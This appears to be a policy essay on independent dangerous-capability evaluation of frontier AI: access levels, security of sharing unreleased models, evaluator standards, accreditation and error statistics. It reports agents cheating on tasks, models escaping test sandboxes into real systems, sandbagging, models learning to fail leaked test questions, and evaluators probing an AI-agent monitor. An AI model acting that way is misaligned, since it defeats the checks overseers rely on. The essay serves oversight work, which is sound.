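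AI agents can now do part of the work. By mid-2026, METR had found that they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Building a simulated network or an automatic grader fits that description fairly well. Agents did much worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating adversaries, which matter most in a threat model. They also sometimes cheated on METR's tasks, so someone has to check any test they build. Agents will therefore probably reduce the cost of a second test environment more than the need for senior experts. This weakens the objection that duplication is wasteful, but it could also make evaluators more dependent on developers. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

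Limiting deep access to a few organisations could also prolong the shortage of experts. People learn much of this work by doing it on real models, and METR has hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time. If only three organisations have deep access, only those three can train newcomers this way. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, Apollo Research argued that independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately search for dangerous abilities, would probably increase the number of people who can do it and bring in more varied methods. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it does this kind of work itself, but the argument is plausible. A government that wanted only a few licensed evaluators could still make taking trainees from universities and smaller organisations a condition of the licence.

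## Can unreleased models be shared safely with many evaluators?

Even a well-staffed evaluator can learn only a limited amount from the public version of a model. That version refuses many dangerous requests and runs behind filters, so a low score may only mean that the safeguards held. Attackers can also start using it the day it is released, so evaluators want access before then. They often want a reduced-safeguard model, which lacks some of the usual refusals and filters. For some questions, they also need to see the model's internal workings or know how the developer trained it.

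Each organisation that gets this access gives a thief another way in, and the harm depends on what the thief could take. A stolen login gives someone the use of the model until the developer notices and blocks it. Stolen notes may show how to get round the safeguards, perhaps in the released model as well. The worst loss would be the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could run it without safeguards indefinitely. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. But evaluators can do nearly all their work without a copy of the weights, so sharing a model with many of them need not involve handing out many copies.

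### What an evaluator can conclude at each level of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combines them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

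| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers, including from reduced-safeguard versions; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, risky subjects in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | How the developer ran its own tests; settings for the model's tools | At least 20 working days |
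| AL3 | The model's internal activity while it works; full control over further training | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

At AL1, a cyber evaluator could run a simulated network attack such as The Last Ones on a model with reduced safeguards. If the model succeeded, it would have shown the ability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an attacker might still get it to succeed with better prompts or some extra training. A biology evaluator would have the same problem. With refusals switched off, she could measure what the model knows about laboratory methods, but not how much more useful it would become if someone trained it on specialist papers.

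At AL2 she could do that training herself and test the model again. If the score barely changed, the first result was probably close to the model's limit. A cyber evaluator could likewise train the model on solved hacking exercises. This retesting matters most when customers will be able to train the model further, or when there is a real chance that someone will steal it.

The probabilities available at AL2 also make some results more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asked it 100 times would get an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but could read the 30% from the probabilities after asking once. This is more useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because a 32-step attack has no single answer whose probability an evaluator could read. It also helps less with models that reason at length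 before they answer, since the probabilities then depend on the reasoning in that particular run.

With AL1 or AL2 access, evaluators cannot rule out that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. With AL3, they could look for signs of this inside the model. Charnock and colleagues base their hopes for AL3 on work with openly available models, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such methods on a closed one. Even with AL3, evaluators would need better tests to find out whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a real laboratory, or whether the model could beat a well-defended network.

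Deeper access seems to allow firmer conclusions. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk it was assessing without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

Evaluators often get less than the twenty working days, or four weeks, that even AL1 requires. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. An evaluator with eight days can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal reports, so a short evaluation period also makes everything else the developer offers less useful.

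The levels measure how much an evaluator can find out, not how much harm a leak could do. A criminal would probably most want the reduced-safeguard model, which AL1 already includes. AL2 and AL3 mainly put the developer's trade secrets at risk, though evaluators would also learn more about the weak points of its safeguards. In extreme cases, someone with AL3 access might reconstruct part of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, because existing technical and legal precautions can deal with most of the added risk. That seems reasonable, but much of the danger of misuse already comes with the most basic access that a serious evaluator needs.

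### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could strengthen their own security before a wider release. Within weeks the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

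Everything else about the case rests on press reports, mostly from Bloomberg, which *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises. A handful of people in a private online group reportedly got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it very probably had access. It is harder to verify that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks. The reports do not describe anyone copying the model's weights.

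Nobody has publicly identified the vendor or reported that it was a safety evaluator. The case is therefore evidence about the risks of giving any third party access, but not that evaluators are careless.

It does suggest that the number of people with access matters more than the number of organisations. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies had probably been able to use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. The earlier formula for leaks gives a similar result if n is the number of people. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting the model leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% with 2,000 people. It is 3% with three evaluators of ten people each, and 18% with twenty such evaluators. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but with any similar figure, a few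 dozen evaluators are much less of a risk than a limited commercial release.

Evaluators can also limit how many people have access to an unreleased model. METR (2026) says that only the researchers working on an evaluation can query the model or see its answers, and everyone else at METR knows it by a codename. Most services accept logins only from approved devices, and METR tests or audits its security at least once a year. It has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers whether an organisation's security controls were well designed on a given date, but not whether they worked over the following months. A five-person evaluator would struggle to copy most of this without help.

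### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

A reduced-safeguard model can also cause harm when no thief is involved. After several failures in the summer of 2026, when models under test got into real computer systems, Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It restarted them with new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards now has to commit to the following:

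- Run the tests in a sealed-off computing environment, by default without internet access, and check the seal before each evaluation. The keys that give access to the model stay outside that environment.
- Before the evaluation, have the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other routes.
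- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet rather than telling it that it has no access. If a tester says there is no connection and the model then finds one, the model may treat the systems it can reach as part of a simulation.

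Most of these practices guard against the model escaping rather than being stolen, though storing the access keys separately probably helps with both. None of them limits the number of evaluators, since any organisation could meet Anthropic's conditions, which Anthropic says it follows itself. However, Anthropic asked testers for a commitment without describing any check on whether they keep it.

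Anthropic shared the blame with the outside testers. It admits that its big security effort that spring overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests were over.

### Access without a copy

Developers usually share an unreleased model through a remote interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it requests over the internet. Developers can also provide some of the deeper kinds of access this way, log each request, and set accounts to expire. The weak point is the login, because every new evaluator needs at least one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that leaked keys can keep working for months. If a stolen key also gives access to the model's inner workings, the thief could do much more than ask it questions.

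Alternatively, the evaluator can send the test to the developer, which runs it and returns the results. Any number of evaluators could do this without access to the model. But the developer would see private questions, and the evaluator would have to trust the results. The evaluator also couldn't change approach partway through, which is a large part of good elicitation. In principle, a secure enclave would solve the privacy problem by running the test in a sealed part of a computer, where neither side can see the other's data. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues judged that such tools still needed to become faster on large computations and easier to operate.

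Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on its computers. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where the other side's experts may read a company's secret source code only on a secured computer and no copies may leave the room. Supervisors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices inside the banks they inspect and can read the relevant systems but not change them.

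An embedded assessment goes further by also letting evaluators use the developer's internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's first attempt, in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. Working on site also did not guarantee deep access, since the evaluators could not query the model they were investigating.

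These assessments looked at how a company controls the AI it uses internally. Embedding helps less with dangerous-capability evaluations, because testing a finished model before release usually needs only a remote interface. Charnock and colleagues list capability tests as a possible later use of embedding, reasoning that some developers may give people deeper access on site than over the internet. If so, embedding would be the most practical way to reach AL3.

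Working on site also creates security risks. Embedded evaluators overhear conversations and learn things unrelated to their task, and an evaluator who visits several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Developers' own systems can also be breached. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a report that AI agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. If all evaluators work inside the developer's systems, any weakness in those systems affects all of their work.

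### Does security limit how many evaluators there can be?

For the most sensitive access, security mainly limits where evaluators work. If the weights never leave the developer's servers, another evaluator adds people and logins but no new copy of them. Far more employees already have similar access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strict enough rules on future jobs, an embedded evaluator could be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be able to move there directly.

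Developers also share sensitive models for other reasons. Anthropic's commercial partners have access to Claude Mythos 5, which the company says runs without cyber safeguards. A developer that lets business partners use such a model can't easily argue that adding a fourth or fifth evaluator would be too dangerous. The developer could reasonably reply that its partners use the model for defence, whereas evaluators look for the most harmful things it can do and record them. That is a weak reason to keep the number of evaluators very low, though it is a good reason to protect their notes.

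Staff time is probably a tighter limit than security. Developers have to vet evaluators, supply them with computers and answer their questions, and evaluators have to spare staff for the work. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. If METR did the same at five developers, it would need ten of its 25 technical staff, and some of its testing before release would probably suffer.

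Some developers already use more than one or two evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choices but argued that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. This suggests that evaluators' access can shrink as their number grows, and that a developer could advertise how many it has while limiting their access.

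### Who gains when the developer chooses?

Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and who neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic judges who meets them. It can also end the arrangement when it likes, an objection Gyges (2026) raises in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Choosing the evaluators benefits the developer even if it never asks for a favourable report. It can pick organisations it finds easy to work with, and schedule reviews for times when it expects good results. It can also turn down a critic on security grounds, and outsiders can rarely tell whether those grounds were genuine. The chosen evaluators also gain experience and reputation. Their rivals lose out, and so does anyone who relies on the results and would have preferred a less familiar team to check them.

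More openness would help somewhat. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to disclose what access they had and on what terms, which would let readers compare developers. Developers could also publish their security requirements and give written reasons when they refuse an organisation that meets them.

International nuclear inspections offer a stronger model. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's approval for each inspector it proposes, partly to protect industrial secrets, but the state cannot choose a different agency. AI developers could have a similar right to object to a particular person, while a public body decided which organisations got access. The FRONTIER Act would not go that far, since developers would apparently still choose among the licensed assessors.

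## Can many evaluators be held to one standard?

A public body that gave more organisations access to models would have to compare their findings. If each evaluator picks its own tasks, tools and thresholds, one may call a model dangerous and another call it safe. Nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had just tested it differently. Whether a model met a legal limit on risk would then depend partly on which evaluator the developer hired. This is the fourth argument for leaving the tests to a few bodies.

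Evaluators can report different scores for the same model just because they count successes differently. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in 30% of attempts. One evaluator reports the average, 30%. Another gives the model three tries, counts any success as a pass, and reports about 66%, which is 1−0.7³. A third does the same with ten tries and reports about 97%. All three measured correctly, but a rule restricting any model that scores above 50% would apply to this one only under the second and third methods.

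### How much results differ between evaluators

Government institutes have run joint tests to see how well their methods agree. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented things when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second exercise, institutes tested the safeguards of two other open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and the institutes concluded that people still needed to check its grading. These exercises mostly covered ordinary knowledge and refusals, so they give little idea of how much results would differ on a serious test of weapons capabilities.

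Two institutes can also test a model together without running the same test. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the American institute gave it 40 public hacking exercises. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The British institute used a different set that included private tasks of its own. Using both sets probably gave a fuller picture of o1, but neither institute could use its score to confirm the other's.

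Biology evaluations have the same difficulty. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US who are trying to make their results comparable. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a score depends on the whole set-up: the model, its prompts, tools and safeguards, the tasks, and the scoring. Running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and evaluators do not always report the setting. Full reporting would explain many apparent contradictions, but it would not show that two tests measure the same ability. A model might answer questions about a laboratory method well and still be poor at helping someone whose experiment has failed.

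Some disagreement would remain even if all evaluators used identical methods. If two evaluators each run the same test ten times on a model that succeeds half the time, chance alone can make their success rates differ by up to about 44 percentage points, at the usual 95% level. With 100 runs each, the figure falls to about 14 points. Evaluators that can run only a few attempts at a long task will therefore get inconsistent results under any standard, as will a single evaluator that repeats its own small test.

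A small field doesn't automatically produce a common standard either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys in which auditors lacked shared standards and tools, in a field that was both fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. Governments have started to work on this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published shared guidance on automated evaluations in July. In a related essay that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for getting round safeguards.

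### Writing the standard, running the tests and checking the testers

The argument for consolidation conflates three jobs that different organisations could do: writing the standard, testing models against it, and checking that the testers do this properly.

The standard is better written by one body. If two bodies each define the point at which a model gives a novice serious help with a weapon, there are two limits, and developers will prefer the looser one. The body could be a committee of evaluators, developers and government scientists who argue over the wording, as long as they publish one text.

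Testing benefits much less from having a single evaluator. A single evaluator's results would be consistent with one another, but nobody would learn whether a second team could reproduce them. If several teams follow the same written method and get very different results, they have found a fault in the method or in someone's work.

For some purposes, evaluators should not use the same method. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists confirming a developer's claims and adding an independent method as separate uses of outside assessment. An evaluator confirming a reported score has to copy the developer's set-up closely, but one checking whether the developer asked the right question should design a different test. A standard that prescribed every task would make scores easier to confirm but rule out independent tests.

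Oversight of evaluators probably works best if one body applies the same requirements to all of them, though it could delegate inspections. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a single expert group for the EU that would publish and update standards, approve evaluators, and audit the tests run by developers, outside evaluators and the EU's own AI Office. Those organisations would still do the testing, so the proposal would centralise standards and supervision without reducing the number of evaluators.

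The EU and the US already share a test developer. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. It already had a similar award from CAISI in the US. This may make EU and US results easier to compare, but a mistake by SecureBio could now affect both.

### What AEF-1 requires

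The closest thing to a common standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, SecureBio and Transluce itself were early adopters.

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, with a checklist that evaluators fill in. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups the main terms under five headings:

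- **Access.** Evaluators seek enough access for the question they are answering and report when they did not get it.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, no payment depends on the findings, and evaluators disclose their funding and other conflicts.
- **Autonomy.** Evaluators choose their methods and control the analysis and the write-up.
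- **Transparency.** Reports give the results, the model version, the tools and settings, and how long the evaluators had.
- **Sensitive information.** Evaluators may withhold dangerous details and trade secrets, but developers may not remove findings because they are unfavourable. Evaluators indicate whether any redactions matter to the conclusions.

These conditions make evaluations easier to compare by requiring evaluators to describe their set-ups. They do not specify the tasks, the number of attempts or the score that counts as dangerous, so two evaluators could comply fully and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

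The rule on redactions is useful in practice. When Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's October assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still could not judge the missing evidence, but they knew roughly where the gaps were.

The independence rules are weaker than they look. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers only staff who work for the developer "simultaneously", so it misses people who recently left the developer or are discussing a job there. Disclosure rules at scientific journals usually cover past ties too, and those at *PNAS* go back 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR did disclose the talks, though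 the checklist question did not require it to, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures.

He also notes that the ban on control covers only the company under test. A rival could control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares the rival held. This is plausible because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum could close both gaps by adding a sentence or two for each, and they are a reason to revise the standard rather than to have fewer evaluators.

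AEF-1 also competes with other guidelines. SecureBio adds several practices, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. Some developers have published principles too. The AI Evaluator Forum said in its September letter that it wanted conditions like those in AEF-1 to become more standardised and enforced. So far, though, evaluators complete the checklist themselves, and the main risk of filling it in wrongly is embarrassment.

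### What accreditation would add

Accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an evaluator meets set requirements, and the body can withdraw it. Unlike a voluntary checklist, it includes an outside check and a penalty.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a small team of virologists could qualify for biology without showing that it can test for cyberattack capabilities. They also propose a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Such a scale would let readers tell a quick check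 from a deep one even when two evaluators had used different tests.

An accreditor could also test evaluators' competence, which none of the terms in SecureBio's summary does. Chemical laboratories routinely analyse identical samples so that accreditors can compare their answers. For AI, the accreditor could give each applicant a set of models with hidden abilities that the accreditor already knows about, and see whether the applicant finds them. Suppose a good evaluator finds a hidden ability 80% of the time and a poor one 30%. If the accreditor uses five models and requires at least four successes, only about 3% of poor evaluators would pass, but about 26% of good ones would fail. To fail fewer good evaluators, the accreditor would need to use more models or allow a second attempt.

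Whether accreditation narrows the field depends on whether the law requires it. If it is optional, a university team without it can still publish, and readers can decide how much weight to give the work. If only accredited bodies may run legally required tests, accreditation works as a licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit and fund evaluators. The funding could help small organisations that cannot pay for their own computing power, but an evaluator that lost its accreditation might lose its income too.

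### How the US opened product-safety testing to more laboratories

In US product safety, many laboratories have tested to common standards for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, lets employers use certain equipment, including much electrical equipment, only after a recognised laboratory has certified it. OSHA's early rules named two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. MET, a smaller laboratory in Baltimore, went to court over this, and in 1988 OSHA set up a programme for "nationally recognized testing laboratories" that any qualified organisation could join. UL and Factory Mutual received automatic recognition for the first five years. MET was the first newcomer, in 1989, and around twenty laboratories now take part.

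To qualify under 29 CFR 1910.7, the federal regulation that governs the programme, a laboratory must have the equipment, trained staff and written procedures for each kind of product it wants to certify. Where the product calls for it, the laboratory must also inspect factories and check that manufacturers use its mark properly. It must be completely independent of the companies that make or sell the products it tests, and of the employers who have to use certified equipment, and it must have a fair way of handling complaints. OSHA reviews each application, invites public comment, and grants recognition for five years at a time.

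Each laboratory puts its own mark on the products it certifies. OSHA accepts all the marks as equivalent for products within a laboratory's recognised scope, because the laboratories test against the same published safety standards. OSHA does not write most of these standards. UL's standards organisation writes many of them, so UL's competitors often test products against UL's rules. An early leader can therefore keep a good deal of influence after it loses its privileged position.

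This precedent suggests that several testers can be held to one standard. It also shows a practical way to separate specialities, since OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards. But laboratories that are officially equivalent may not be equally strict, and manufacturers have some opportunity to shop around because they choose and pay the laboratory.

AI is harder to certify than a power drill, whose safety standard can stay useful for years because drills and their hazards change slowly. Developers release frontier models every few weeks, and a test that was hard in spring may be too easy by autumn. A factory inspector can also check that a new drill matches the certified one, but AI developers keep training and adjusting their models. UK AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, so a certification mark for AI would need to specify the exact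 model version and probably an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit finding to lapse when its main assumptions stop being true.

### Who may evaluate under current rules

No country yet has an AI programme as developed as OSHA's, but governments are creating a lot of demand for evaluators. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The rules and proposals differ greatly in what they require and who may do the work.

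| Rule or proposal | What developers must do | Who may do the work | Likely effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Have outsiders evaluate their models | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators | Widens it, if many organisations count as qualified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Get a yearly audit of compliance with the law | An independent third party | Widens it |
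| White House accord | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company picks | Widens it eventually, but favours established names at first |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Retain a verification organisation | Licence-holders only | Narrows it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Use a registered evaluator | Anyone who registers | Widens it |

Charnock and colleagues quote the EU code and the Illinois law. The code applies to developers that sign it, and its effect depends on what "adequately qualified" means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on this question. The code also makes an exception for developers that search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office sets very high requirements, more developers could use this exception, and a rule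 meant to guarantee good outside evaluations would produce fewer of them.

Under the Illinois law, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it, and an auditor checks each year whether they have complied with the law. A firm with experience of corporate audits could do much of that audit without running any dangerous-capability tests. The law will therefore probably bring in new auditors faster than it brings in people who can elicit a model's full abilities.

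Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by a White House deadline, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Officials and companies agreed the deadline on 3 December, which left four weeks to sign a contract. That is very little time to vet a newcomer, so companies without an auditor will probably turn to organisations that another developer already uses. A single auditor is enough to satisfy the pledge, though some signatories may do more. Anthropic already had three evaluators in October and was talking to others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

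Congress is divided over whether to restrict who can become an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's licences would protect against evaluators who are incompetent or too eager to please developers, but the licensing rules are still unwritten and could admit three organisations or thirty. Registration, as in Anthropic's draft, would let in newcomers quickly, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about how good the evaluators are.

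The department could set strict licensing requirements without limiting licences to a few large organisations if it copied OSHA and licensed evaluators separately for each risk. A biology specialist would then have to meet the requirements for biology only. The bill already gives specialists some opportunity to take part by allowing subcontracting, but a subcontractor depends on a licence-holder to hire it and may not control the final report.

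Having many separate sets of rules also makes evaluations harder to compare. A developer that operates in Brussels, Springfield and Washington could need three assessments with different scopes and different tests of independence. Mutual recognition would reduce this duplication, much as an American employer can accept a product with any recognised laboratory's mark. It would be safe only if each government trusted the others to remove bad evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement even about which risks matter most, so full mutual recognition probably won't happen soon.

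### How one standard can make the tests worse

A standard can lock in a method that turns out to be poor. Suppose a government had decided in early 2025, before the Active Site laboratory trial, that a model was dangerous in biology if it beat most virologists on written questions. The rule would have seemed reasonable, and evaluators who followed it would have agreed with one another. But the trial suggests that such a test does not predict very well how much practical help a model gives beginners.

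Standards bodies are wary of prescribing detailed methods. NIST's *Outline* for a proposed standard on AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature. Ziosi and colleagues found that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and cover narrower systems. There is not yet a stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. A detailed standard for biological evaluations written today would have to settle questions that specialists still dispute.

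Revising a standard helps if it happens fast enough. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its threshold. The EU taskforce proposal includes the more unusual duty of identifying evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety. A regulator could also set the question instead of the method. It might require evidence on whether a model helps a novice through a particular stage of making a weapon, and let evaluators choose between expert-marked questions, a laboratory trial or something new. Scores would be harder to compare, but evaluators could adopt a better method without waiting for a committee.

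A shared test also gives developers a fixed target. Companies often train models to score well on popular tests, but they usually benefit from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model may therefore learn to fail or refuse the test questions while keeping the underlying ability. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a set of hazardous questions but has learned to fail the quarter of them that leaked. It would score 30% and pass a rule that set the limit at 35%. A developer could cause this accidentally by training the model to refuse a collection of dangerous questions that included some from the test.

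SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks entirely private and regularly comparing scores on them with scores on the rest. It also puts identifying text in its tests so it can search for leaks, and gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tell which tasks to train on. In the example above, the model would still score 40% on the private tasks. But with 100 private questions and 300 shared ones, a gap of ten points would arise by chance roughly one time in fifteen, so small private sets can miss quite serious contamination. Government programmes use similar methods. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme that tests models on blind data.

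Private tests seem to bring back the original difficulty, since evaluators with different secret questions cannot easily compare scores. Examiners in education handle this by including a few common questions in different versions of an exam. Evaluators could each run a small shared set of tasks alongside their own private set. If two evaluators got similar results on the shared tasks and different results on the private ones, the private tasks probably differed in difficulty or measured different things. Evaluators would need to replace the shared set regularly. Developers could still train on it, but they would gain little if no decision depended on it alone.

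Evaluators could disagree about what to do even if their measurements were perfect. NTI's working group plans an exercise that gives evaluators the same finding and has them decide what it means for safeguards and release. The organisers will then try to determine whether differences come from how people read the evidence, what they assume about attackers, or their thresholds for acting. If most of the differences come from thresholds, governments could resolve much of the inconsistency by agreeing on a limit, without reducing the number of organisations that test against it.

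## How much does a second evaluator add when both can make the same mistake?

Having several organisations test against a shared limit helps only if they don't all miss the same danger. Two evaluators can go wrong for unrelated reasons, as when one has a bug in its software and the other misreads a result. But they can also make a common-cause error, in which a single fault misleads both, for instance because they rely on the same flawed questions. The risk of such errors is a reason not to rely on one or two evaluators, but it also limits the gain from adding more, because the new ones may share the fault.

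### What a second check is worth

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and let c be the probability that a common-cause error hides it from every evaluator. If no such error occurs, each evaluator independently misses the ability with probability a. The probability that all n evaluators miss it is then c+(1−c)a^n, where the first term is the probability of a common-cause error and the second is the probability that there is no such error but every evaluator makes its own mistake.

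The table compares the case where c and a are both 10% with one where a single evaluator is just as unreliable but all errors are independent.

| Number of evaluators | Chance that all miss the danger, with c = a = 10% | Chance that all miss it, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0.7% |

When evaluators can make the same mistake, adding a second lowers the risk of missing a danger by about eight percentage points, and adding a third lowers it by less than one. Adding more cannot bring the risk below 10%. If the first evaluator has missed the danger, the second will also miss it 57% of the time, because the first miss makes it more likely that the shared test is flawed.

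Making evaluators more different can therefore help more than adding more of them. With two evaluators, halving c to 5% cuts the risk from 10.9% to about 6%, roughly six times the benefit of adding a third evaluator with the same weaknesses. The formula also gives some support for concentrating talent. A single excellent evaluator with only a 2% chance of making its own mistake would miss the danger 11.8% of the time, nearly as good as two average ones, though its skill would not reduce c.

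The 10% figures are invented. An accreditor could get real ones by giving two evaluators the same models with planted abilities, as it might when testing their competence. If each evaluator missed 20% of the abilities and both missed the same 12%, their errors would clearly overlap, since independent errors would coincide only 4% of the time. With these results, the formula gives an a of 10% and a c of about 11%. The accreditor would need about 100 planted abilities to show this overlap. With 20, it would expect about two joint misses, compared with about one if the errors were independent, and that difference could easily be luck. The method would also reveal only the shared blind spots that the accreditor had thought to test for.

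### The price in false alarms

A second evaluator can also raise an alarm about a harmless model. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, and any alarm counts, the chance of a false alarm rises from 10% with one evaluator to 19% with two and 27% with three. (These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If they share causes too, the rise is smaller.)

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many models are dangerous. The next table shows 100 hypothetical models, 10 of them dangerous, with c and a still at 10%.

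| Rule | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Safe models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.9 | 9 |
| Two evaluators, any alarm counts | 1.1 | 17 |
| Three evaluators, any alarm counts | 1.0 | 24 |
| Three evaluators, two must agree | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second evaluator causes about 10 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model it catches, and the third causes about 90. A developer could reasonably object to holding back that many safe models, but a government that thinks a missed danger could kill thousands of people might still accept the false alarms.

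Requiring two out of three evaluators to agree does better than a single evaluator on both counts. But the majority can overrule one evaluator who has found a real danger. If only one evaluator raises an alarm, the release decision could instead wait until further testing is complete. This takes longer but avoids blocking a model because of one team's mistake.

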